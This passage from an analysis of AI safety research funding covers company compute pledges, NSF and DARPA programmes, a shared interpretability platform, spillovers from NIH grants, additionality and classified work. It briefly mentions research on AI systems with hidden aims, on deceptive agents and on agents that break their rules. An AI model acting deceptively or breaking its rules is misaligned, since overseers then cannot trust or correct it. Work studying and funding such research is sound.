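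Company spending is the largest unknown. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The company dissolved the team responsible the following year, so the promise is not a reliable measure of what it spent. In the *Science* article, Bengio and the others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but this is a target rather than an estimate. In his own model, Gan assumes that safety research gets 5% of a company's computing power.

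Outsiders would struggle to check any such figure. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use. Even an auditor with full access to the records would have to decide whether to count an experiment as safety research if it made a model both more honest and more capable.

### Does ordinary research help indirectly?

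The best example supporting the indirect hypothesis is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that lets American researchers see the internal computations of large language models. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for it, and universities previously had nothing like it. The grant was almost as large as the first round of the safety programme, and it may do more than that round for research on hidden aims, which depends on access to a model's activations. But as with other shared computing, users don't have to study hidden aims.

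The methods from NSF's safety programme may carry over less well. Many, like the factory tank proof, show that a system stays within a set of safe states, and nobody knows how to list such states for an agent that writes software and sends emails. *Science of Safe AI* acknowledges that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, and that strong mathematical limits on language models are hard to achieve in practice. Methods that search for rare failures look more promising because they need only a way to recognise a failure. A team could adapt a search for unusual traffic accidents to find situations in which an agent breaks its rules.

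Medical research offers some evidence on how often public money helps a field the funder did not have in mind. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by the economist Pierre Azoulay and three co-authors, traces grants from the US National Institutes of Health to scientific papers, and from those papers to the company patents that cited them. It separates the effect of the money from the effect of a promising subject by using quirks in the funding rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents, and about half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

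At first glance, this supports the hope that research on self-driving cars will help with deceptive agents. AI methods are at least as general as biological ones, and the same kind of network can drive a car or write a letter.

A patent suggests that a company expects to make money, which weakens the parallel. The medical discoveries spread to other diseases partly because those diseases had paying patients or insurers. In AI, the same incentive would lead companies to apply results to products, including more powerful models, rather than to problems that no customer will pay to solve. Azoulay's finding therefore supports the absorption hypothesis about as well as the indirect one.

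The value of unplanned benefits also depends on which fields receive them. If half of a programme's useful results help other fields, spread evenly over 20 of them, each field gets only 2.5% of the results. A funder who cares about a particular field would do far better to fund it directly, unless the programme produces a tool that the field especially needs, which the Northeastern platform may be. It can also take many years for a grant to lead to a patent, which is too slow for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon.

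### Missing records and classified work

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. NSF lists the projects it has funded, so independent readers could sort the abstracts from both rounds of its safety programme and weight them by award size. DARPA could do the same for AI Forge when it names the winning teams. Agencies could also publish a short final report on each grant, listing the tools the team released and who has used them.

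Additionality is harder to measure because it requires records of proposals that were not funded. Funders keep these confidential to protect applicants' ideas, so outsiders cannot see whether a panel turned down good research on hidden aims in AI systems. An agency could let a few outside researchers follow rejected teams in confidence. Additionality was low if most of those teams did the same work with other money, and high if most gave up the subject.

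Public funding totals leave out classified research. They still give a minimum for the amount spent on catastrophic-risk problems, since secret projects can only add to it, but the true share of funding that goes to these problems could be higher or lower than the public share. Suppose a government spends $100 million on public AI research of this kind, including $20 million on catastrophic-risk problems, and another $100 million in secret. The public share is 20%, but the true share is 10% if none of the secret work addresses catastrophic-risk problems and 60% if all of it does.

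Secret work could plausibly fall at either end of that range. Intelligence agencies have good reason to study how models might help someone make a biological weapon, and publishing the results would be dangerous. Armed forces also have good reason to spend heavily on drones that recognise their targets in bad weather, which is a reliability problem. Secrecy also weakens the indirect route, because university teams cannot build on tools they don't know about, and researchers who move from classified to public projects have to leave most of their findings behind.
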